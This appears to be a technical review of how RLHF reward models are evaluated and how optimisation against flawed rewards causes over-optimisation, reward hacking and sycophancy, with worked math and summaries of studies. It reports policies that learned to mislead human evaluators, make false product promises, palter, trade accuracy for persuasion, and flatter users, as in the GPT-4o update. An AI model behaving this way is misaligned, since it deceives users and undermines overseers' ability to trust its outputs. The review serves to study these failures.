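*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the strongest reward models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench, but they tested only four reward models and the p-value was 0.07. Among those four, higher hard accuracy on chat questions was associated with policies whose performance depended less on style.

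Malik and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, and factuality was the most predictive of RewardBench 2's six parts.

The results for reinforcement learning were less encouraging. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, from a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 achieved with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on a different set of prompts. A reward model that does well on fixed responses therefore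 may not accurately score the responses that a particular policy produces. The outcome tests also focused on capabilities, so they provide little evidence about whether a policy will persuade honestly or express caution.

### Measuring the spread directly

Developers could test for weak identification with four answers to each question: a correct and a wrong one, each in a plain and a polished version. Experts would check the facts, and the two answers in each style should match in length, confidence and technical detail as well as layout. For reward model $k$, let $A_k$ be the average score of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones at equal style. Let $S_k$ be the average score of the polished answers minus that of the plain ones at equal accuracy. The quantities to compare across models are the relative spreads:

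$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(A_k)}{|\mathrm{mean}(A_k)|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mathrm{sd}(S_k)}{|\mathrm{mean}(S_k)|}$$

Dividing the spread by the mean matters because the raw spread depends on the size of the style change in the test. In the linear example, the relative spread across new batches of labels would be about 14% for accuracy and 4% for style.

The models should differ in more than their seeds. Training each on a random resample of the labelled prompts would show the uncertainty from limited labels, and using several pretrained models would show how much depends on prior training. A standard deviation estimated from five models is accurate only to within about 35%, and from twenty models to within about 16%, so a small group could detect only a large difference in standard deviation between accuracy and style.

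If reward models varied widely in how much they reward accuracy, that would be good evidence that accuracy was weakly measured. The average reward for accuracy matters too, because models that agree could share an error. In one example from RM-Bench, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to one that confused superposition with entanglement. If twenty models all gave a gap of 0.01, they would agree closely while barely penalizing the error.

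A test for persuasion would compare an honest argument with a misleading one. Developers would need to check that the two are about equally convincing to readers who don't know which is which. Otherwise the misleading argument might score higher only because it is more convincing.

None of these studies makes this comparison for factual accuracy or persuasion, and quite possibly nobody has. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the seeds but didn't compare the spread for accuracy with the spread for style, while Liu and colleagues built suitable pairs but didn't compare retrained copies of the same reward model. The claim that ordinary preference data determine accuracy less precisely than style therefore lacks a direct test. The pretrained T5 models and the RM-Bench pairs are public, so a first attempt for accuracy would take fairly few resources, although models that small may not know enough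 facts for a fair test.

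## How optimisation acts on poorly measured directions

An error in a reward weight affects users only through the responses a policy learns to give. Training changes the probabilities of responses the policy could already produce, so the damage depends on the policy as well as the error.

### How far each feature moves

Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. To see what this does to features, take a single prompt and a linear reward with fitted weights $\hat w$. Suppose that the features $\phi$ of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Under the optimal policy, their density is proportional to

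$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\hat w^\top \phi\Big)$$

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution, with the same covariance and a new mean:

$$\mu^* = \mu + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma \hat w$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same result. Each feature moves by its variance times its weight, plus the sum of its covariances with the other features, each times the other feature's weight, all divided by $\beta$. A feature with no weight will therefore still move if it varies together with one that has a weight.

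In the earlier example of style and accuracy, the true weights are 0.5 and 1. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 among the policy's responses and a covariance of −0.4, so more polished answers tend to be somewhat less accurate, perhaps because they make more claims that can be wrong. The table gives the shifts in units of $1/\beta$ for several fitted accuracy weights, with the style weight always correct at 0.5.

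| Fitted accuracy weight | Shift in style | Shift in accuracy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true weight) | +0.10 | +0.80 | +0.85 |
| 0.3 (learned from inattentive raters) | +0.38 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| 0.2 | +0.42 | 0 | +0.21 |
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

Training mostly improves accuracy when the reward model uses the true weights, but mostly improves style when it uses the accuracy weight learned from inattentive raters. If the accuracy weight is below 0.2, training makes the policy less accurate, even though any positive weight is enough to rank a correct answer above an equally polished wrong one.

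The accuracy weight in the earlier example had a standard error of about 0.14. If inattentive raters label the data, the estimate will fall below 0.2 in roughly a quarter of datasets, whereas with fully attentive raters it would have to be off by more than five standard errors to fall that low. The true reward rises in every row, so a developer who tracked only overall quality would see an improvement even as accuracy fell.

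Doubling $\beta$ halves all the shifts but leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and the weights and the covariance determine the direction.

The covariance also makes it hard to predict the effect of removing an unwanted feature from the reward. Deleting the style weight from the inattentive raters' reward raises the accuracy shift from 0.1 to 0.3. If the covariance were +0.4, the same deletion would lower the shift from 0.5 to 0.3. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed distribution of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that pushes the policy towards another unwanted feature. Developers have to look at the responses of the policy trained on the corrected reward.

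### Does training seek out weak directions?

It is natural to expect that optimisation will exploit whatever the data measured worst. The normal model allows a direct test of this idea.

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance depends only on the distance between their means. Here it equals $\hat w^\top \Sigma \hat w/(2\beta^2)$. If $w$ is the true weight vector, the policy's gain in true reward minus the penalty is

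$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,w^\top \Sigma \hat w \;-\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\hat w^\top \Sigma \hat w$$

This is largest when $\hat w = w$, where it equals $w^\top \Sigma w/(2\beta)$. The shortfall from using the wrong weights is $(\hat w - w)^\top \Sigma (\hat w - w)/(2\beta)$. If the errors average zero and have covariance matrix $V$, the expected shortfall is

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma V)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An uncertain weight causes a large loss only if the policy's responses also vary a lot in the direction it applies to.

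Suppose the training pairs are independent draws from the same reference policy. The feature differences within pairs then have covariance $2\Sigma$. If raters split about evenly, $N$ labels provide an information matrix of $N\Sigma/2$, so $V = 2\Sigma^{-1}/N$. $\Sigma$ cancels in the expected shortfall, which is $k/(N\beta)$ for $k$ features. In this setting, every direction contributes the same $1/(N\beta)$, so the shortfall is not concentrated in poorly measured directions. A feature that rarely varies has an uncertain weight, but the policy also can't move far along it.

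Measuring a direction poorly leads to a larger loss when the policy can vary more along that direction than the training data did. In the 10,000-pair example, accuracy differed in only 2% of pairs. Independent draws from a policy would produce that much variation if its accuracy had a variance of 0.01. The policy in the table has a variance of 1, which is 100 times as large. The error in the accuracy weight therefore causes a loss of $0.01/\beta$, compared with only $0.0002/\beta$ for the error in the style weight.

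The combined shortfall is still only about 2.4% of the $0.425/\beta$ gain that the true weights would achieve. It grows when accuracy and confidence vary together in the training pairs, as in the example where they matched in 190 of 200 cases. If they remain equally correlated in the policy's responses, uncertainty about their weights reduces the gain by $0.02/\beta$. If the policy can vary them independently, with a variance of 1 for each, the loss rises to $0.105/\beta$, about a quarter of the achievable gain. A language model could plausibly vary them independently, since it can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one.

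Inattentive raters cause a much larger loss. An accuracy weight of 0.3 instead of 1 reduces the gain by $0.245/\beta$, or 58% of the achievable gain. At least in this example, a precisely measured but distorted tradeoff does more harm than a weakly measured one, which counts against the claim that weak measurement is the main problem.

The shortfall depends on the policy's own variation even when the distributions aren't normal. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) bounds the shortfall for any reward function by the variance of the reward error, divided by $\beta$. The variance is taken over responses from a policy that lies between the true optimum and the learned one.

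### Where the simple model fails

The equal-loss result assumes that the reward is linear in a fixed list of features, that raters split fairly evenly, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Errors cause a larger loss in directions where raters nearly always agree, because those labels are less informative. A neural reward model may use thousands of features. With 1,000 features and 10,000 pairs, the formula gives a total loss of $0.1/\beta$, so many small errors can add up.

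Normal distributions also let a feature increase indefinitely, but a correct paracetamol dose can't become more correct. Lamparth and colleagues therefore restrict features to a finite range and treat the normal formula as the limiting case when that range is very wide.

For rare responses, the formula can be wrong by a factor of several hundred. Suppose the reference model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and a faulty reward model scores it 5 higher than every other response. With $\beta = 0.5$, the normal formula predicts that the answer's probability will rise from 0.01% to about 0.11%. But the exact policy multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and gives the answer 69% of the time. Ten thousand training pairs drawn from the reference model would contain this answer about twice, providing almost no evidence against the high score.

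### Selecting a response also selects its error

Best-of-$n$ selection favours responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score adds an independent normal error of the same size. The response with the highest score out of 16 will have an average score of about 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a response with score $s$, when quality and error both average zero, as

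$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the selected response has an average quality of 1.25 and an average error of 1.25, even though the errors average zero over all 16 responses. Selecting with a perfect reward model would have given an average quality of 1.77.

This kind of error makes selection less effective, but quality still rises as $n$ grows. Quality can fall if the reward model makes larger errors on worse responses. Suppose 19 out of 20 responses are ordinary, with a quality of 0, and the reward model correctly scores them 0. The remaining one in 20 is of an unfamiliar kind with a quality of −1. Few training pairs contained this kind, so the reward model's error on it is +2 or −2, with equal chance.

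If the error on unfamiliar responses is −2, selection almost never returns one. If the error is +2, selection returns one whenever one is available, which happens 56% of the time with 16 candidates and 96% with 64. Averaged over both cases, quality falls by 0.28 with 16 candidates and by 0.48 with 64. Quality falls even though the errors cancel on average in the scores, because only overestimates affect which response is selected. The selection rule ignores how well the data measured a response, but large overestimates are more common where the data are thin.

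### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation becomes stronger. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

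The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing those results.

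Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mostly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training pairs, so the reward model would keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stopped helping. Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because quality would then keep rising with the score.

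Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not produce a better policy at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Similarly, changing $\beta$ in the linear example alters how far the policy moves but not its direction.

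This experiment separates over-optimisation from rater error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. But it reduces quality to a single number, so it doesn't show whether accuracy declined before style did.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

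Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can safely take a policy. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable for any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the average reward by more than

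$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the quality of any others. Once the KL divergence $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, moving the policy further can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Tenfold more data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

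They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, curves based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the best gold score, which is too close to show which fits better. Curves based on $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. Under the fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, the last 270,000 comparisons account for only about a third of the total improvement.

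The theoretical model leaves out generalisation between responses through shared features, which is how reward models normally score new text. The empirical result is more relevant here. It suggests that collecting more pairs of the same kind is an expensive way to improve a policy, though it doesn't show whether pairs chosen to vary accuracy would do better.

### Low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy

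Over-optimisation can persist even when a reward model is accurate on average, as Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) explain in a summary of their conference paper. They measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a sufficiently low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

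Any distribution that includes every possible response is guaranteed to be safe if the average error is small enough, but the error this guarantee allows is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so the rarest has a tiny probability, and a reward model could hardly ever reach the required accuracy.

A distribution is unsafe for a given error tolerance if there is a bad policy whose responses together make up a smaller share of the data than that tolerance. A reward model can badly overrate these responses and still have a low average error if it is correct everywhere else. In the earlier example, overrating one response in 10,000 by 5 adds only 0.0005 to the average error, but the resulting policy gives the harmful answer 69% of the time.

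Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. If the training data contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, the reward model could score such answers highly with little effect on its average error. Adding examples of that style would fix this gap, but there may be many others. If there are 100 bad policies whose responses don't overlap, then in any dataset the responses of at least one policy make up no more than 1% of the data. No dataset would then be safe if the tolerance for average error is 1%.

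They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has at least one bad response to which the reference model gives a low enough probability. Strengthening the penalty helps, and doubling $\beta$ to 1 in the earlier example reduces the harmful answer's probability from 69% to about 1.5%. But the reward error needed to make a response of probability $p$ as likely as all others combined is only about $\beta\log(1/p)$. When $\beta$ is 1, that is 9.2 for a one-in-10,000 response, and only twice as much for a response 10,000 times rarer.

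These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could have a low average error, but not that training is likely to find one. Neural networks often generalise better than worst-case theory suggests, and a model may recognise dangerous instructions despite the emojis. The authors describe the results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. However, the results do show that low average error isn't sufficient evidence of safety.

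### Direct preference optimisation is exposed too

DPO learns from the same noisy labels as a reward model. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) describes two ways chance results for rarely compared responses can mislead DPO.

In Type I reward hacking, a poor response appears better than it is. Suppose an initial model gives responses A, B and C equal probability. The dataset compares the good response A many times but the poor response C only once, against A. If C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, C will still win that comparison 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. When it does, DPO raises C's probability relative to A's based on one unreliable label.

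Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in some three-response problems, this lowers the reward by more than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. The result covers DPO and several related methods, including some designed to reduce over-optimisation. The probability can stay at about 10% as the dataset grows if C becomes proportionally rarer. A response that appears in one pair on average appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and 27% of 37% is 10%.

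Staying close to the initial model doesn't prevent this error. The initial model already gives C a third of its probability, so even a policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of only 1.1. The penalty measures distance from the initial model, but C is risky because it is rare in the *dataset*. Rashidinejad and Tian note that guarantees for one of the methods depend on the initial model having produced the training responses. Developers often violate this condition by reusing preference data from other models, which creates the same mismatch that made weak measurement harmful in the normal model.

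Type II reward hacking makes a good model worse when the initial model already favours a good response, but that response rarely appears in the dataset and loses those few comparisons by chance. Suppose a model answers an uncertain medical question 90% of the time by recommending a pharmacist, and the true reward for this response is 1 higher than for the alternatives. With $\beta = 0.5$, training on the correct reward would raise the response's probability to 98.5%. If a few unlucky labels make its estimated reward 1 lower than the alternatives instead, training reduces its probability to 55%.

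This kind of error can go unnoticed in best-of-$n$ when other good candidates are available, because the underrated response isn't selected. But if the underrated response is the safest thing the initial model does, training can remove good behaviour the model already had. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can also happen with a probability of at least about 10%, and reduce reward by more than 0.1 on the same scale, even when the initial model is the best one available.

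## What happened in models trained on such rewards

A trained policy's responses can help identify what was wrong with its reward. Developers can show them to new raters of the same kind as those who labelled the data. If the learned reward has risen but these raters like the responses less, the policy has over-optimised. If the raters like them more but experts find them no better, the problem is probably the raters' own judgement, which the reward model learned correctly. Weak measurement is harder to detect because it appears as differences between policies trained on separate batches of labels, and few researchers train enough policies to see them.

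### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' approval with correctness, using models of about 7 billion parameters, which are now old and small. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

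The researchers trained the question-answering policy with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The other came from a reward model trained on 8,525 ratings that people gave, without a time limit, to arguments about this kind of question. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 for a program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as strongly as people's judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

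For 250 questions per task, human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
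| Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained version's errors had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's quotations and statistics looked more relevant, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

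These results don't look like ordinary over-optimisation, because approval from new people rose. Programming is the clearest case of a precisely specified but harmful preference. The reward there had no sampling error and applied the same checks people make, so the policy learned to pass those checks. But the reward didn't use preference pairs, so the programming result isn't evidence about what preference datasets measure.

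The question-answering results are more ambiguous. Arena pairs probably include few cases where two answers about a long passage differ only in accuracy, so weak measurement could explain the first column. But the task-specific ratings covered this kind of question, and the acceptance of wrong answers still rose by almost the same amount, 24.1 points compared with 23.5. Better coverage doesn't seem to have helped.

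However, the paper's summary of its training data lists the question, the options and the argument among the inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model couldn't check quotations against the text and had to score arguments mostly by how plausible they sounded. More labels wouldn't have fixed that, and the comparison between the two rewards is weak evidence about coverage.

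Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the original rewards. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused most of the original increase.

### Promises that users couldn't check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants in a simulated online shop before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A user asked for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the price. The assistant's information confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature, ruled it out, or left it unclear. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model claimed that the product had the feature.

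| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | +1.8 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | +3.0 |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | +2.8 |

The last column follows from the two before it and gives a rough idea of which claims received more reward. If training reached the optimum under a KL penalty, the log-odds of a claim would change by about its reward advantage divided by $\beta$. If true claims had received more reward than false ones, the number in the bottom row would have been negative. The actual numbers suggest that a false promise received at least as much reward as a true one.

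The paper also reports that RLHF increased deception more when the assistant had no information than when it knew the feature was missing. The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second, a difference that is statistically significant but not very large.

This is easy to explain if users rate the conversation before they receive the product. A user who hears that a cheap phone supports 5G is pleased whether or not it does. Such ratings precisely measure the harmful preference for good news, but they contain no information about how much users value the truth, because users can't see whether the news is true. In the attention model, their attention to accuracy is zero.

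Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost the relevant information. They asked it multiple-choice questions, took the probability it gave each answer as its belief, and correlated these beliefs with what it told users. Their *Bullshit Index* is 1 minus the absolute value of this correlation. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. They conclude that the model mostly still had the information but reported it less faithfully. That seems right, although answer probabilities are only a rough measure of belief. A model that says yes to almost everything will also score high on the index, whatever the reason.

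The researchers estimated how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the benefit that users got from their purchases. After RLHF, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A rater who checked every sentence for factual errors could miss it. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from unverified claims stayed at roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

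The shopping scenarios exaggerate the problem, because real users can often check some of what an assistant tells them. Paltering increased by 57.8% in these scenarios, but by only 7.9% in a broader set of assistant tasks and 4.1% on political questions. A language model judged these responses, and people agreed only slightly with one another about which kinds of misleading language the responses contained. The counts of false product claims are more reliable because the researchers could check the claims against a known list of features.

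### Training for persuasion on purpose

Wen and colleagues' policies learned to convince people as a side effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) deliberately made models more persuasive and measured the effect on accuracy. Their experiments show that there can be a tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy, but they don't show that ordinary preference data hide it.

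In three studies with 76,977 British adults, participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that argued for it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they sampled at least 12 replies and sent the one this reward model scored highest. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

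| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with replies selected by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models fine-tuned to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Largest Llama model told to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

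Lower accuracy was more likely a by-product of whatever made the replies persuasive than the reason they persuaded people. Telling a model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but no detectable gain in persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

The standard account of policy optimisation predicts this kind of by-product. The reward model predicted belief change and had no separate term for accuracy, so if the more persuasive replies in a sample also tend to be slightly less accurate, selecting for persuasion will lower accuracy. Choosing among 12 replies is fairly mild optimisation, so the 2-point fall may understate what longer training would do.

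Models that imitated successful conversations became more accurate without becoming less persuasive, perhaps because many of those conversations came from a stronger model. The large difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. The paper treats them as equal in scale and attributes the difference to OpenAI's post-training, but outsiders can't tell which part of that training was responsible.

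The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 overall. Most of the difference came from making about four times as many claims, and the rest from an error rate nearly twice as high.

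A reader has little time to check so many claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

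The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because after coaching the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation without becoming significantly more persuasive. The models in this study also relied on a prompt that told them to provide information, so their advantage isn't evidence that preference training makes models more persuasive. But the advantage suggests that a rater comparing two long, well-informed replies may be judging under the conditions in which people are easiest to persuade.

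### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made the model flatter users more.

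Suppose, for example, that a flattering response scores 1 point below an honest one on the main signal but 2 points above it in users' ratings. If the total reward is the main signal plus $c$ times the ratings, the flattering response's total is higher by $2c - 1$. That difference is negative when $c$ is 0.4 and positive when $c$ is 0.6. A developer who raised $c$ from 0.4 to 0.6 because user ratings help to catch unhelpful answers would also reverse the model's incentive to be honest, perhaps without noticing.

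OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

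The episode is best explained as a case where the data clearly measured a harmful preference. Users rewarded agreeable responses, and new users in the test also liked the resulting model, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. A user may also like a reply at first but not endorse it a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces an earlier statement by the company, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with the model change over time.

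OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake. The company published no measurements of how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, and no experiment that removed the user ratings while keeping the other changes. The account gives some support to the idea that developers can settle safety tradeoffs by accident. But this accident came from how OpenAI combined several rewards, and it could have happened even if every preference had been measured perfectly.

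### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training will make a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with a false claim in a particular prompt, and $p'$ the probability after optimisation with a KL penalty. Their results imply

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

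Training increases agreement with a false claim if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's own responses is higher among those that agree than among those that correct the claim. When optimisation is weak, this is nearly the same as agreeing responses having a higher average reward than corrections. If the reference model almost never agrees with the claim, training has little agreement to amplify.

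If the Bradley-Terry model holds and labels are unlimited, the difference in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction on average, because a few comparisons in which they overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

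Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are grovelling and win 1% of the time. If every correction has a reward of 0, the tactful responses score about 0.4 and the grovelling ones about −4.6. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about −0.1.

With $\beta = 1$, however, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.35, so a model that agreed half the time would agree 57% of the time. Optimisation nearly eliminates the grovelling responses and makes the tactful ones more common, so the resulting flattery would be harder to recognise. An audit that compared average rewards would have wrongly predicted a fall in agreement.

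Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed received the higher average score. Best-of-$n$ selection made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

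The theory assumes unlimited labels, so the sycophancy it describes comes from raters' preferences and wouldn't disappear with more data. The experiment is less conclusive about the cause. Real reward models learn from limited labels, so a high score for agreeing with a particular mistake could reflect raters' preferences or a chance error. The rates were similar across reward models, but that could happen even if each model scored agreement higher on different prompts. If models trained on separate batches of labels made the same mistakes on the same prompts, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

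The paper conjectures that sycophancy will be worse when people rate responses to their own prompts, because they may hold any misconceptions the prompts contain. This fits the earlier finding that Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, strongly favour agreement even with invalid moral claims, although those voters also differ from paid raters in other ways.

The paper proposes subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. The smallest amount that stops agreement from increasing is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio in the formula, or about 0.3 in the example. This requires a detector for false claims and for agreement with them, and a policy might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

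### Training that improved accuracy or safety

Preference training doesn't always make models less truthful. On the 60% to 70% of prompts where the reward models scored correction above sycophancy, stronger selection made responses more truthful.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of preference training with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using a first-generation Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Factual accuracy was similar across methods on prompts like those in the training data. On new kinds of prompts, models trained with DPO or a related method called KTO were the most accurate, and the supervised model was the least accurate. PPO and DPO gave the best safety results.

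Some of the factual improvement could come from fuller answers, because the judge, a larger Llama model, compared each response with a reference answer for completeness as well as accuracy. Its judgements matched those of human experts in 77.6% of factual cases and 98.4% of safety cases, so the safety result is more reliable. The study was not designed to measure persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more convincing.

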